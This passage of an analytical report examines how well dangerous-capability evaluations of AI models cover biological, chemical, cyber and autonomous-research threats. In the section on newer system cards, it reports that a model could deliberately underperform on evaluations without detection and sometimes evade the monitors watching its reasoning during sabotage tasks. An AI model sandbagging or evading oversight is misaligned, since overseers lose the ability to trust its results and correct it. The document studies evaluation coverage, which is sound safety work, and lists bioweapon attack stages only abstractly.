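The concern in the third domain is that a model could do AI research with little human involvement. Because this dangerous activity is an ordinary job, the tasks can be real parts of that job.

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed SWE-bench among the commonly used tests of autonomous capabilities. In SWE-bench, the model has to fix problems that people reported in open-source software. These problems come from a population that someone could list, which is rare among the suites described here. But that population covers only software maintenance in Python, and developers use the results as a sign of much broader autonomous capabilities.

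RE-Bench, from the evaluation organization METR, is closer to the job in question. It consists of research engineering tasks, and METR compares the model's results with human experts' solutions. The Forum describes tests of this kind as having defined success metrics, such as an algorithm's efficiency. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on and when to give up on an idea, and there is no obvious metric for either decision. As with ABC-Bench, the need for a clear score favors some parts of the work over others.

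This is the only one of the three domains where developers could carry out a practice analysis much like the one for nurses, because an AI company employs the people who do the job. The company could also ask them what slows them down.

### Testing the bottleneck instead of the domain

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds of assessment. A *relative* assessment compares a new model with one a developer has already judged safe. A *bottleneck* assessment tests for abilities that experts think would remove an important barrier. A *threat simulation* has people work through a large part of a route to harm, with and without the model.

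The Forum's examples of bottleneck assessments show how developers have matched tests to threats. For biological weapons, OpenAI compared a model's virology troubleshooting with that of professionals, and Anthropic compared a model's weapons knowledge with that of people at several levels of expertise. For cyberattack, Anthropic used capture-the-flag challenges and Google DeepMind tested evasion. For autonomous research, the example is RE-Bench. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have since used the ABC-Bench tasks.

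The argument for this approach is that an attacker has to complete every step of a route. Suppose a route has five steps, and novices with a model's help succeed at one of them at most 5% of the time. Then they can complete the whole route at most 5% of the time, even if the model makes the other four steps trivial, so the developer can skip testing those four. An algebra test score instead adds up the strands, so a pupil who fails all the quadratics can still get 75%.

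If the argument holds, a small suite can support a strong conclusion, but every route has to include the tested step. The Forum notes that helping someone build a weapon and helping them steal one call for different evaluations, so a model that fails at a building step might still be useful to a thief. The 5% limit also applies only to a single attempt, so someone who could make 20 independent attempts would have up to a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

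Some routes have no single bottleneck. If an attacker has a 60% chance at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five is about 8%. A model that raises each chance to 80% roughly quadruples the total, to 33%. A developer looking for a large improvement at one step could miss this increase.

The Forum also warns that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck. Its example is ideation, or coming up with new biological threats. A model that fails at ideation could still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Attackers can also combine a model that is good at ideation with one that is good at carrying out the ideas. Each model passes its own assessment, but together they overcome both bottlenecks.

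A related objection to WMDP is that the true bottleneck is access to materials and equipment rather than knowledge. Li and colleagues replied that laboratory automation and outsourcing may weaken that barrier, that some knowledge helps people get around it, and that knowing about more harmful agents increases the expected harm even if the barrier remains. These are good reasons to test knowledge, but they also imply that bottlenecks change, so a suite built around the current one may test the wrong step in a few years.

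Two studies that CSIS describes show how much the choice of bottleneck can matter. In one, nonexperts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people did practical laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of steps. A developer who took protocol writing as the bottleneck would have found the first result alarming, while one who chose laboratory work would have found the second reassuring. Both choices could be right for different actors, since a trained technician may need only a protocol, while a novice may also lack laboratory skills.

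Developers can test some of these assumptions directly. They could give novices an expert's protocol for working with a harmless organism and see whether they can finish the work. If most still fail, novices need more than a good protocol, and a model that writes good protocols removes less of the barrier than one would infer from its score.

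## What does a threat-based blueprint look like when it is written out?

In December 2025, researchers led by Gary Ackerman of the company Nemesys Insights published the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, a blueprint for testing how much AI models could help with attacks using bacteria. It divides such an attack into parts and records which part each test item belongs to. The focus on bacteria is a trial before any extension to viruses and other agents. The AI Safety Fund supported the work, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

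Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, use an example to explain why they wanted this structure. Suppose two models each answer 100 biosecurity questions, divided into ten equal groups that measure different aspects of the threat. One model gets four questions right in every group, scoring 40. The other gets every question right in five groups and none in the rest, scoring 50. Whether the higher-scoring model is more dangerous depends on which five groups it got right.

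They also thought existing benchmarks neglected non-biological work, such as choosing a target or avoiding the police. Their domain includes the decision to attempt an attack, because access to a model might make someone more confident of succeeding.

### Five levels, from category to prompt

The framework has five levels. A *category* is a broad activity, such as production, and an *element* is one component of it. A *task* is a specific thing an attacker would do as part of an element. A *query* is a question an attacker might ask to complete a task, and a *prompt* is the exact wording a tester gives the model. The categories, elements and tasks define the domain, and the prompts are the items.

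Unlike a school blueprint, this one has only one dimension. The algebra grid crosses topics with cognitive levels, so a teacher can see whether the quadratics items test only recall. The published version of this framework has no columns for what the model has to do, such as recalling a fact or planning a series of steps.

Ackerman and colleagues drafted the categories and elements from earlier work, then asked ten biosecurity experts to review them. The experts' current and former employers included the White House, the FBI and several universities. They were asked to look particularly for missing or misunderstood elements, a broader task than that of Lawshe's panels, which voted on items one at a time. But people who start from someone else's draft may find it harder to notice what it leaves out.

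The same ten experts then listed the tasks. The researchers asked them to be as comprehensive as possible, to start with the elements they knew best and the tasks they thought most important, and to choose tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years. That should keep the list from going out of date quickly, though a step that only a new technology makes possible would be missing until someone added it. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 117 tasks.

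Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote the queries. The second group, mostly graduate students or people of similar ability, stood in for attackers without much training. At least three people worked on each task, or five if the ten experts thought AI could help with it extensively. Each person was to write about 5 to 15 queries per task. Together they wrote 2,991, which the researchers then cut to 1,361.

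The table shows how the tasks and the remaining queries are spread over the nine categories.

| Category | Elements | Tasks | Share of tasks | Queries | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 12.8% | 181 | 13.3% |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 6.0% | 91 | 6.7% |
| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 6.8% | 133 | 9.8% |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 20.5% | 279 | 20.5% |
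| Production | 4 | 20 | 17.1% | 268 | 19.7% |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 8.5% | 113 | 8.3% |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 12.8% | 171 | 12.6% |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 4.3% | 30 | 2.2% |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 11.1% | 95 | 7.0% |
| Total | 27 | 117 | 100% | 1,361 | 100% |

### Do the queries follow the tasks?

Porter's alignment index, which compares a test with its standards cell by cell, works equally well for comparing two columns of this table. The calculation here is this report's own, based on Ackerman and colleagues' counts. The absolute differences between the two columns' shares add up to about 13.4 percentage points. The index is 1 minus half that total, or 1 − 0.067 ≈ 0.93.

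The queries are divided among the categories in close to the same proportions as the tasks, which is expected because people wrote roughly the same number of queries for each task. The largest mismatch is in operational security, which has 7.3 queries per task against an average of 11.6. The researchers removed questions that apply to any terrorist plot, including many about avoiding detection, and this probably explains most of the gap.

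Nine categories are also very coarse, which can hide gaps in coverage. For example, all 30 queries on attack enhancement could cover just one of its five tasks, and the index would be the same.

More seriously, the index can't show whether the task list reflects where the danger lies. Like range scores in school tests, the number of tasks in a category depends partly on how finely the experts divided the work. If they had split every production task in two, production would have had 40 of 137 tasks, or 29% instead of 17%, and the writers would have produced about twice as many queries for it. A category also gets more tasks if there are many ways to do the same thing, although an attacker needs only one.

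Suppose an official believes that most attackers fail at production or weaponization. The official gives each of these two categories 30% of the weight and divides the other 40% equally among the remaining seven. The same 1,361 queries have an index of only 0.64 when measured against those weights.

### Nobody weighted the categories

The framework does not weight its categories by importance. Its developers had some of the information needed to do so, because the experts labeled each task as either essential to an attack or helpful but not strictly necessary. These labels resemble the ratings of how critical each activity is in the survey behind the nurses' licensing examination. The experts' ratings of how much AI could help with a task affected how many people wrote queries for it, but those ratings reflect what AI might add rather than how much the task matters.

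Leaving out the weights is defensible. Ackerman and colleagues point out that information that greatly helps a low-skilled terrorist might be useless to someone in a state weapons program, so one set of weights couldn't suit both. They want users to add up the results at whichever level they need and decide for themselves where the risk is greatest. But a user who averages over all the prompts is also weighting each category, by the number of prompts in it.

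Nemesys Insights has since used explicit weights on a smaller problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how an expert graded people's written laboratory protocols using the company's list of 14 indicators, each weighted by its importance to overall success. The parts of one protocol are much easier to weight than the parts of a whole attack, because everyone grading the protocol knows what it is supposed to produce.

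Liu and colleagues recommend that a suite's tasks match the steps of a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can use them together to estimate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. Ackerman and colleagues found that the process often loops back on itself and has many alternative routes, so they call their list a "schema" instead of a "chain". To estimate a model's overall effect on an attack, an evaluator would therefore need to know which tasks are alternatives and which must all succeed, in addition to having good weights. The experts recorded whether each task applied to every attack or only to certain agents, aims or pathways, which would help with this.

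### From more than 7,000 candidates to 1,010

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe gathering more than 7,000 candidate prompts from people writing through a website, exercises in which people played attackers, and existing benchmarks. They then removed duplicates, checked whether each remaining prompt could signal uplift, and carried out quality control, which left 1,010 prompts, or about one in seven.

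A prompt could signal uplift only if it was hard to answer with ordinary search tools. The developers recorded four reasons for keeping a prompt: the information was not on the web, the question needed more analysis than a simple search could provide, the information was available but took hours to gather, or an ordinary search gave a wrong answer.

They justify this filter by arguing that much information about biological weapons is already public, and that a model that accurately repeats it is unlikely to change what anyone can do. An official deciding whether to allow a model's release has good reason to care about the difference the model makes.

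But the filter changes what the items represent. Suppose two categories each have 100 good candidate prompts, and a search engine can easily answer 80 of them in one category and 20 in the other. After the filter, the first category has 20 prompts and the second has 80. The new balance reflects where search engines do badly, regardless of how the attacker's work is divided between the categories. Dropping the algebra items that nearly every pupil gets right has a similar effect.

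*Diagnostic value* (how much an item reveals about uplift) therefore conflicts with representativeness. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which proposes a way to generate safety, security and privacy benchmarks, holds that neither of two similar properties can make up for a lack of the other. A benchmark that measures the right thing is still uninformative if its items don't distinguish between models, and distinguishing between models doesn't help if the items measure something else. But even if every item in the bacterial set is relevant and diagnostic, the set as a whole can still misrepresent the domain.

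A score on the filtered set will probably understate how much of the domain a model can handle. If a model answers half of the 1,010 prompts well, it could presumably also answer many of the easier questions the researchers removed. This understatement doesn't matter if the developer reports only what the model adds to a web search.

The filter can also miss some uplift because it judges questions one at a time. A plan might depend on 200 facts, each of which takes ten minutes to find. The filter might remove all 200 questions, yet finding all the answers would take a person more than 33 hours, and a model could supply them in one afternoon. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that a model would provide uplift simply by finding or combining information much faster than a person could. Keeping questions that take hours to answer solves only part of the problem, because the filter could still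 remove a long list of quick ones.

The researchers had already narrowed the domain when they cut the queries from 2,991 to 1,361. They removed questions that people could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates, and set aside some that were too specific. They also removed questions about terrorism in general, even though these were relevant to a biological attack. They thought these belonged in a broader set of security benchmarks and kept them for possible use there.

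There is also a sensible reason to leave questions about secret communication out of the bacterial set. If every weapons suite included the same questions on this topic, a model that answered them well would look more dangerous on every suite because of a single ability. But a biological attacker still has to communicate secretly, and a developer who runs only the bacterial set learns little about whether the model helps with that. To cover the attacker's work, someone must also build and run the general set.

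After these choices, the set represents questions specific to bacterial attacks that ordinary search tools couldn't easily answer at the time. That is reasonable to measure, but anyone reporting a result should describe it in roughly those words.

### A pilot with one model

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of the prompts on one unnamed open-source model. It reports that 15 experts evaluated 942 responses. The prompts have no answer key, so the experts rated each response for accuracy, completeness, novelty, how likely a user was to accept it, and how dangerous it would be if made public.

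On scales from 0 to 10, the responses averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for danger. The model was often right but seldom gave enough detail to carry out a task. About 10% of responses reached 6 on all three scales, and 1% reached 8. Ackerman and colleagues converted several such percentages into grades and gave the model B+ at the lower threshold and A− at the higher one. They concluded that the model currently posed a relatively low biosecurity risk.

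The researchers discarded any score more than a quarter of the scale away from the median. If three experts rated a response 2, 3 and 9 for danger, they would drop the 9, even though the third expert might have seen something the others missed. In this pilot, however, the rule changed the medians by less than 2%.

The results by category also show how the balance of the blueprint had shifted by this stage. Ackerman and colleagues don't list how many responses they scored in each category, but the numbers can be worked out from the percentages they publish. For example, the percentages for attack enhancement, 5.6%, 33.3%, 77.8% and 94.4%, are 1, 6, 14 and 17 out of 18. The same method gives whole numbers for all nine categories, which add up to 1,228 instead of 942. The researchers most likely counted some prompts twice because they had scored them with two different bacteria.

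Production accounts for 318 of the 1,228 responses, or 26%, compared with 17% of the tasks. Operational security accounts for 29, or 2%, compared with 11% of the tasks. Porter's index is 0.83 between the tasks and the scored responses, down from 0.93 between the tasks and the queries. Part of the change probably comes from scoring some prompts twice, which could happen only to prompts that name a bacterium.

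These accidental weights made little difference for the model in the pilot, because its results were similar in most categories. If each category counted in proportion to its tasks, the share of responses that reached 6 on all three scales would fall only from 10% to about 9%. The weights could matter more for a model with uneven abilities. If a model gave accurate, complete and dangerous answers to every weaponization prompt and harmless answers to all the others, 9.7% of its responses (119 of 1,228) would cross the threshold, and it would get an A.

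Anyone who looked at the results by category would notice the problem at once, which is an advantage of a blueprint. But Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the overall grade to decide whether to release a new version, for instance by withholding the version if the grade falls to C or lower at the lower threshold. A separate limit for each category would be safer.

One set of category results also seems wrong. It is supposed to show the percentage of responses that are either dangerous or both accurate and complete. At the lower threshold, 17.8% of all responses counted as dangerous and 42.3% as complete, so the total can't be more than about 60%. The published overall figure of 47.6% is within that limit, but the figures for the nine categories range from 76% to 94%. They seem to include responses that were accurate but incomplete.

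A pilot with a single model shows that experts can use the prompts and rating scales, but not that a better-graded model would be less useful to an attacker. Testing that would require results from several models and a separate measure of how much each one helps people.

### Criticism and restricted access

In *BioVeil MATRIX*, Provatas, Self and colleagues (2026) mainly criticize the framework for centering on tasks. They call it an important step toward realistic threat scenarios, but say it lacks an explicit scale for how far a model's help escalates and an account of misuse as a process with stages. Their own system for classifying the risks of biological AI agents has a four-level scale, from refusing to help to laying out a workflow that someone could implement.

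The criticism is fair for AI agents, which can carry out a long series of steps. Each response to the bacterial set is rated separately, so the ratings wouldn't show that a series of harmless-looking answers had added up to a workable plan. Ackerman and colleagues leave agents, automated laboratories and specialized biological design tools for later work. The complaint about escalation is weaker for single answers, because the completeness ratings already distinguish vague advice from instructions detailed enough to follow. The nine categories are also stages of a kind, running from the decision to attack through to the attack's delivery.

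Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody on the project has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. The experts therefore had to reason from past cases, and an attacker with strong motives might find a route that none of them considered. For this reason, the researchers say that benchmarks aren't enough and that developers should also have people play the part of attackers.

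Outsiders can do little to check for such gaps. The public version of the first paper withholds the details of the last four categories, and only vetted users may see the list of 117 tasks, because the developers fear that it could guide a real attack. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it keeps most readers from looking for missing tasks as they could with a published curriculum or MITRE's catalogue of cyberattack methods. The same ten experts helped write the framework and, according to Ackerman and colleagues, validated it, whereas Sireci and Faulkner-Bond would have an independent panel validate it. A second group of vetted experts could write its own task list from the 27 elements without seeing the first list, then compare the two, as in Cronbach's check with two teams, though this wouldn't reveal an element missing from the 27.

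## How much of the domain do existing suites cover?

Few suites come with a task list like Ackerman and colleagues', so outsiders have to work out what a suite covers from other material. Some have audited the questions in public benchmarks, and others have read the reports that companies publish with their models. The two kinds of audit measure different things, because a topic missing from public benchmarks may still appear in a company's own suite.

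### How benchmark developers choose their items

Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 papers in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six conferences, up to 2024, and narrowed them down with a keyword search, an AI model and then human readers. A team of 29 experts answered 21 questions about the papers, including what each benchmark claimed to measure and where its items came from.

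About 78% of the papers defined the ability they tested. Bean and colleagues considered nearly half of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. In 61% of the benchmarks, the ability was a composite of several smaller ones. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite separately. Otherwise the total score depends on how many items each part happens to get, as in an algebra test without a blueprint.

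About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on *convenience sampling*, which means taking items from whatever dataset is easy to get, and 12% used nothing else. Reusing an exam is a common example. Problems from a mathematics competition that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers.

More encouragingly, 55% used at least some *targeted sampling*, in which developers define a set of tasks and deliberately choose items from across it. This is the closest equivalent to following a blueprint. Only 17% drew any items at random from a defined set of tasks, and 7% drew all their items that way. The standard error for a random sample applies directly only to that 7%.

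These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers published academic benchmarks, so it leaves out the weapons tests that companies keep private. It does show what is normal in the field many evaluators come from, which is some reason to ask how those evaluators chose their items.

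### Sorting 194,955 questions

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared public benchmarks with a list of what evaluators should look for, taken from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code turns the AI Act's requirements into specific commitments. The list names 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber ability, and nine *propensities*, or behavioral tendencies, such as hallucinating (stating false information as fact).

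The corpus had 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, contributed the most, with 115,700. BBQ, a test of social bias, contributed 58,492. The others were CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard, Humanity's Last Exam and TruthfulQA.

An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions. It received each question with its answer and short definitions of the 22 categories, and returned the categories that applied. Its instructions were to include a category if the question tested it directly, if a correct answer necessarily demonstrated it, or if it was the question's main focus.

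The model found no questions on evading human oversight, on self-replication or self-improvement, or on automated AI research. It found five on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 31 on offensive cyber ability. It classified more than 100,000 as tests of hallucination.

To check the model's labels, five researchers labeled a sample of 597 questions by hand. At least two of them independently labeled about a fifth of the sample. Agreement between the model and the researchers was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, again on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

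Those are good figures, but they are weak evidence about the rare categories. If the model's counts are right, a sample of that size had about an 85% chance of containing no questions on autonomy, cyberattack or weapons, so the check can't show whether the model would recognize one. Finding no questions on self-replication in the sample would be unsurprising even if the whole corpus contained nearly 1,000 of them.

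Agreement also doesn't make the labels right. The model labeled 9,502 questions as testing the ability to process several kinds of media, which is 81% of all its capability labels. Prandi and colleagues say that most of these are text-only questions that merely mention something visual, such as a geometry problem that describes a diagram.

The zeros are still believable, since nobody would expect a commonsense quiz or a set of exam questions to include a task on self-replication.

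#### Training questions in the count

Prandi and colleagues' figure of 115,700 questions for MMLU looks far too large. TIB's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) dataset* lists 15,908 questions in the test. The download also includes 99,842 questions labeled "auxiliary_train", according to *hendrycks_test*, TensorFlow's catalogue page for the dataset. Subtracting those from 115,700 leaves 15,858, 50 fewer than TIB lists. Prandi and colleagues almost certainly counted the training questions, although they don't mention doing so.

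If so, about half of the questions in the corpus, and roughly 270 of the 597 in the human check, are ones that companies don't use when they report an MMLU score. Removing them would leave the three zeros unchanged but would change the other percentages a lot. For example, BBQ would go from 30% of the corpus to 61%.

Prandi and colleagues report 88.2% coverage for the risk of harmful manipulation, compared with 0.8% for cyberattack and 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The 88.2% is misleading because it combines questions from several related categories, including hallucination, which covers wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. Only 642 questions had the label for manipulating, persuading or deceiving people.

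#### What the corpus left out

More importantly, these six benchmarks are general tests, not dedicated dangerous-capability suites. Prandi and colleagues include SecureBio's biology tests, used by OpenAI and Anthropic, in their table of tests that companies report, but leave them out of the corpus. They also leave out coding tests such as SWE-bench because they consider coding accuracy to have little direct relevance to safety. That choice may partly explain the zero for AI research, since coding tests are the common benchmarks closest to that work.

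Including one dedicated benchmark would have made these counts much higher. The public version of WMDP has 1,987 questions on cybersecurity and 1,681 on biology and chemistry, whereas the whole corpus had 31 and 17 on the corresponding capabilities.

Prandi and colleagues say they wanted to examine what companies commonly offer as public evidence. Their audit supports the conclusion that a company reporting only its scores on these six benchmarks would have shown almost nothing about whether its model was dangerous. But they acknowledge that companies also commission specialized tests, often confidentially, and those tests may cover the missing capabilities.

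### Searching for one facet at a time

Sorting questions into a fixed list of categories can reveal only which categories lack questions. If the list has one category for programming, a benchmark can fill it with questions about a single programming language, and the sorting won't show that other languages are missing. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for finding such gaps.

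A user describes an ability, such as writing a function in the programming language Go, in ordinary words. An AI model writes three example questions that would test it. The tool then searches about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites for the closest matches in meaning, and an AI model removes any that are clearly off topic. The whole search takes about five seconds.

Diddee and colleagues used the tool on 20 broad skills, with six versions of each that differed in one respect. The table shows the share of search results for writing a function that an AI judge rated fully relevant.

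| Programming language | Relevant results |
|---|---|
| Python | 87% |
| C++ | 74% |
| Rust | 48% |
| JavaScript | 35% |
| Java | 29% |
| Go | 10% |

A high score for "programming" on these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of a model's ability to program in Go. The gap was smaller for creative writing, where the share ranged from 76% for fantasy stories to 52% for historical fiction.

Ten language-technology practitioners made 4,260 judgments about the search results. On average they found most of the results relevant, but for queries about skills, their rankings agreed only weakly with the AI judge's (a correlation of 0.17). Small differences in the table may therefore mean nothing, but a drop from 87% to 10% is harder to dismiss, and a keyword search showed the same general pattern.

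The percentages describe search results, so they don't give the number of Go items or how many a benchmark should have. Users also have to think of searching for Go before they can find that it is missing. For a dangerous-capability suite, the queries could come from the threat model. A vetted team could search a company's private tasks for each of the 27 elements in the bacterial framework and quickly find which elements have no items.

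### The three missing capabilities in newer reports

Companies describe their new models and report their own safety test results in *system cards*, also called model cards or model reports. OpenAI's cards from 2026 include tests for at least two of the three capabilities for which Prandi and colleagues found no tests.

One of these is evading oversight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that pushed the model to get past the systems monitoring its reasoning. The model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it, and could sometimes evade them when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI says this evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so the evidence shows more about what the model can do than about what it would do unprompted.

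The other is AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the evaluations used to assess whether a model reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached that threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, didn't.

Coverage of self-replication is less clear. The GPT-6.2 card divides dangerous capabilities into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The EU Code puts self-replication and self-improvement in one category, but a model could be good at AI research and still be unable to copy itself to another computer and keep running there. A test of AI research would therefore not measure self-replication.

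These tests narrow the gap for regulators who read system cards, but they don't narrow it much for outside researchers, because few people can repeat a test that depends on OpenAI's internal monitors, whereas anyone can download MMLU and run it on a new model.

### Biology, stage by stage

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, examined what eight AI companies had published about their biology evaluations. Anthropic described ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta reported less, and Ho and Berg found no published evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

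Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP and LAB-Bench, which covers general biology research. Ho and Berg considered the virology test by far the most informative, because its questions draw on practical laboratory experience relevant to making pathogens. They were less impressed by the part of LAB-Bench in which models look for errors planted in published protocols, since an attacker can download the correct protocol.

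They found that companies had barely tested two parts of the process: hands-on skill and access to facilities. People learn hands-on skill by doing laboratory work and struggle to put it into words, so neither written questions nor trials in which people only write plans can measure it. A virology laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, and at most one of Anthropic's trials seemed to touch on how someone might get access to one.

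Ho and Berg weren't sure how much these gaps mattered. They noted that experts don't seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory. They also thought the existing tests covered a decent portion of the process. They based this judgment on reading the reports, since they didn't sort individual items by stage and much of the material was private.

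#### What has changed since

The Frontier Model Forum's six stages, from ideation to amplification, show where newer tests have added coverage.

One small test now covers ideation. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's account of asking two leading pandemic scientists to try to get dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker with little specialized knowledge might, and concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into new threats. OpenAI, for understandable reasons, published none of the details, so readers can't tell which kinds of threat the scientists tried. People who wrote detailed prompts might also have gotten further.

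Design has gained the most coverage. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists predictions about virus shells, protein function and how coronaviruses enter cells. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI added EUREKA-Bench, in which the model develops new methods for computational biology, and Bio-Probe, in which it predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If a model predicted 70% of them correctly, the standard error of its score would be 10 percentage points, or more if results from the same laboratory tend to be similar.

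For acquisition, the main addition is a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening. SecureBio included it among the agent tasks in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and used a screening-evasion test again in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio also had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, which helps avoid the refusals that left gaps in Liu and colleagues' results. But the screening test doesn't cover the money, equipment or premises an attacker also needs.

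The build stage already had many troubleshooting questions. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four knowledge benchmarks, so more questions of that kind would probably reveal little. A newer evaluation by Sequitur Research, which Turner also quotes, gave GPT-6.2 Astra several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work. Without further guidance, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, handle samples and recover from its mistakes.

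This simulation partly addresses the gap in hands-on skill, because a model that can run an automated laboratory makes a person's own skill less important. But simulated samples leave out much of what can go wrong with real ones. The simulation also assumed a well-resourced, advanced facility, so it did not address the problem of access at all. OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for a worrying result. The laboratory trial that CSIS describes tested hands-on work more directly, though with older models.

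None of the tests that OpenAI names in the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum is specifically about release or amplification, though some of the "Biorisk knowledge" questions may cover these topics.

Outside testers can fill only some of these gaps before a launch. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report 18 days later, on November 13. That may be enough time to run existing benchmarks and have experts question the model, but it is hardly enough to build a new test for a stage that lacks one.

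#### The missing chemistry

Companies often report biology and chemistry together, which can hide a lack of chemical evaluations. The "Biological and Chemical" section of the GPT-Rosalind-6 addendum lists eight evaluations, and none of their names refers to chemical weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table comparing eight companies, reports that Anthropic prioritized biological risks for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran no chemical risk evaluations, internally or through outside testers.

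Some skills carry over, since biological and chemical attackers both have to plan and obtain materials. But making a toxic compound doesn't require growing cells or assembling DNA. Good coverage of virology is therefore weak evidence about chemistry, which is easy to miss when the two share a heading.

### What STREAM asks companies to report

To judge coverage from a system card, a reader needs to know what each test was for and how its developers chose the items. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a 28-criterion standard for reporting such details about chemical and biological benchmarks. Twenty-three outside experts commented on drafts of the standard.

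Three of the criteria concern *threat relevance*. A report should state which capability each test measures and which threat model it informs, including the type of attacker, the kind of weapon and what AI help would be worrying. For full credit, it must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and note any major limitations. It should state which scores would count as evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether the company set those scores before running the test. It should include one example item with an answer, redacted if necessary, and say how representative that item is.

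The report should give the number of items the model attempted. If they are only part of a longer test, it should also give the original number and explain how the company chose the subset. Unlike a random half of a test, a half picked for difficulty may not represent the original domain.

None of the 28 criteria requires a blueprint. A company could use 48 questions about one laboratory technique, describe them honestly and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can follow the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. But a careful reader of the company's report would notice that all 48 questions were about the same technique.

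#### How three reports scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored each test separately because companies often describe one test much more fully than another. The table shows how many criteria the best-described test in each report met at least partially.

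| Report | Criteria met at least partially | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

No report printed an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what would prove its conclusions wrong. Of these omissions, the lack of example questions makes coverage hardest to judge. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". If those questions were spread evenly over the nine categories of the bacterial framework, each category would have three or four. They could also all be about one category, and readers cannot tell from the report.

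Question format can matter too. On the single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test that OpenAI used, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. On SecureBio's recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format did not show.

Reed and colleagues all helped write the standard they were applying, which could have made them strict. They partly guarded against that by having two people score most tests independently and inviting the companies to object. They also chose reports among the most detailed available, so the average report in spring 2025 was probably worse. All three reports came out before STREAM, so we can't tell from the scores whether companies have improved since.

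### Coverage by domain

The table draws on these audits, the suites described earlier, and OpenAI's reports from 2026, so other companies may test some domains more and others less. "Thinly tested" includes parts of the domain for which these documents list no test.

| Domain | Tested | Thinly tested | Can't be judged from public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting; biological design; evading DNA screening | New threat ideas; hands-on work; access to facilities; release and amplification | Which steps the private question sets cover |
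| Chemical weapons | General knowledge, through WMDP | Practical steps toward a weapon | Whether tests labeled "biological and chemical" contain much chemistry |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Little, with no category of its own in the GPT-6.2 card | Nearly all of the domain | What governments test in secret |
| Cyberattack | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Reconnaissance, at least in WMDP | The contents of private challenge libraries |
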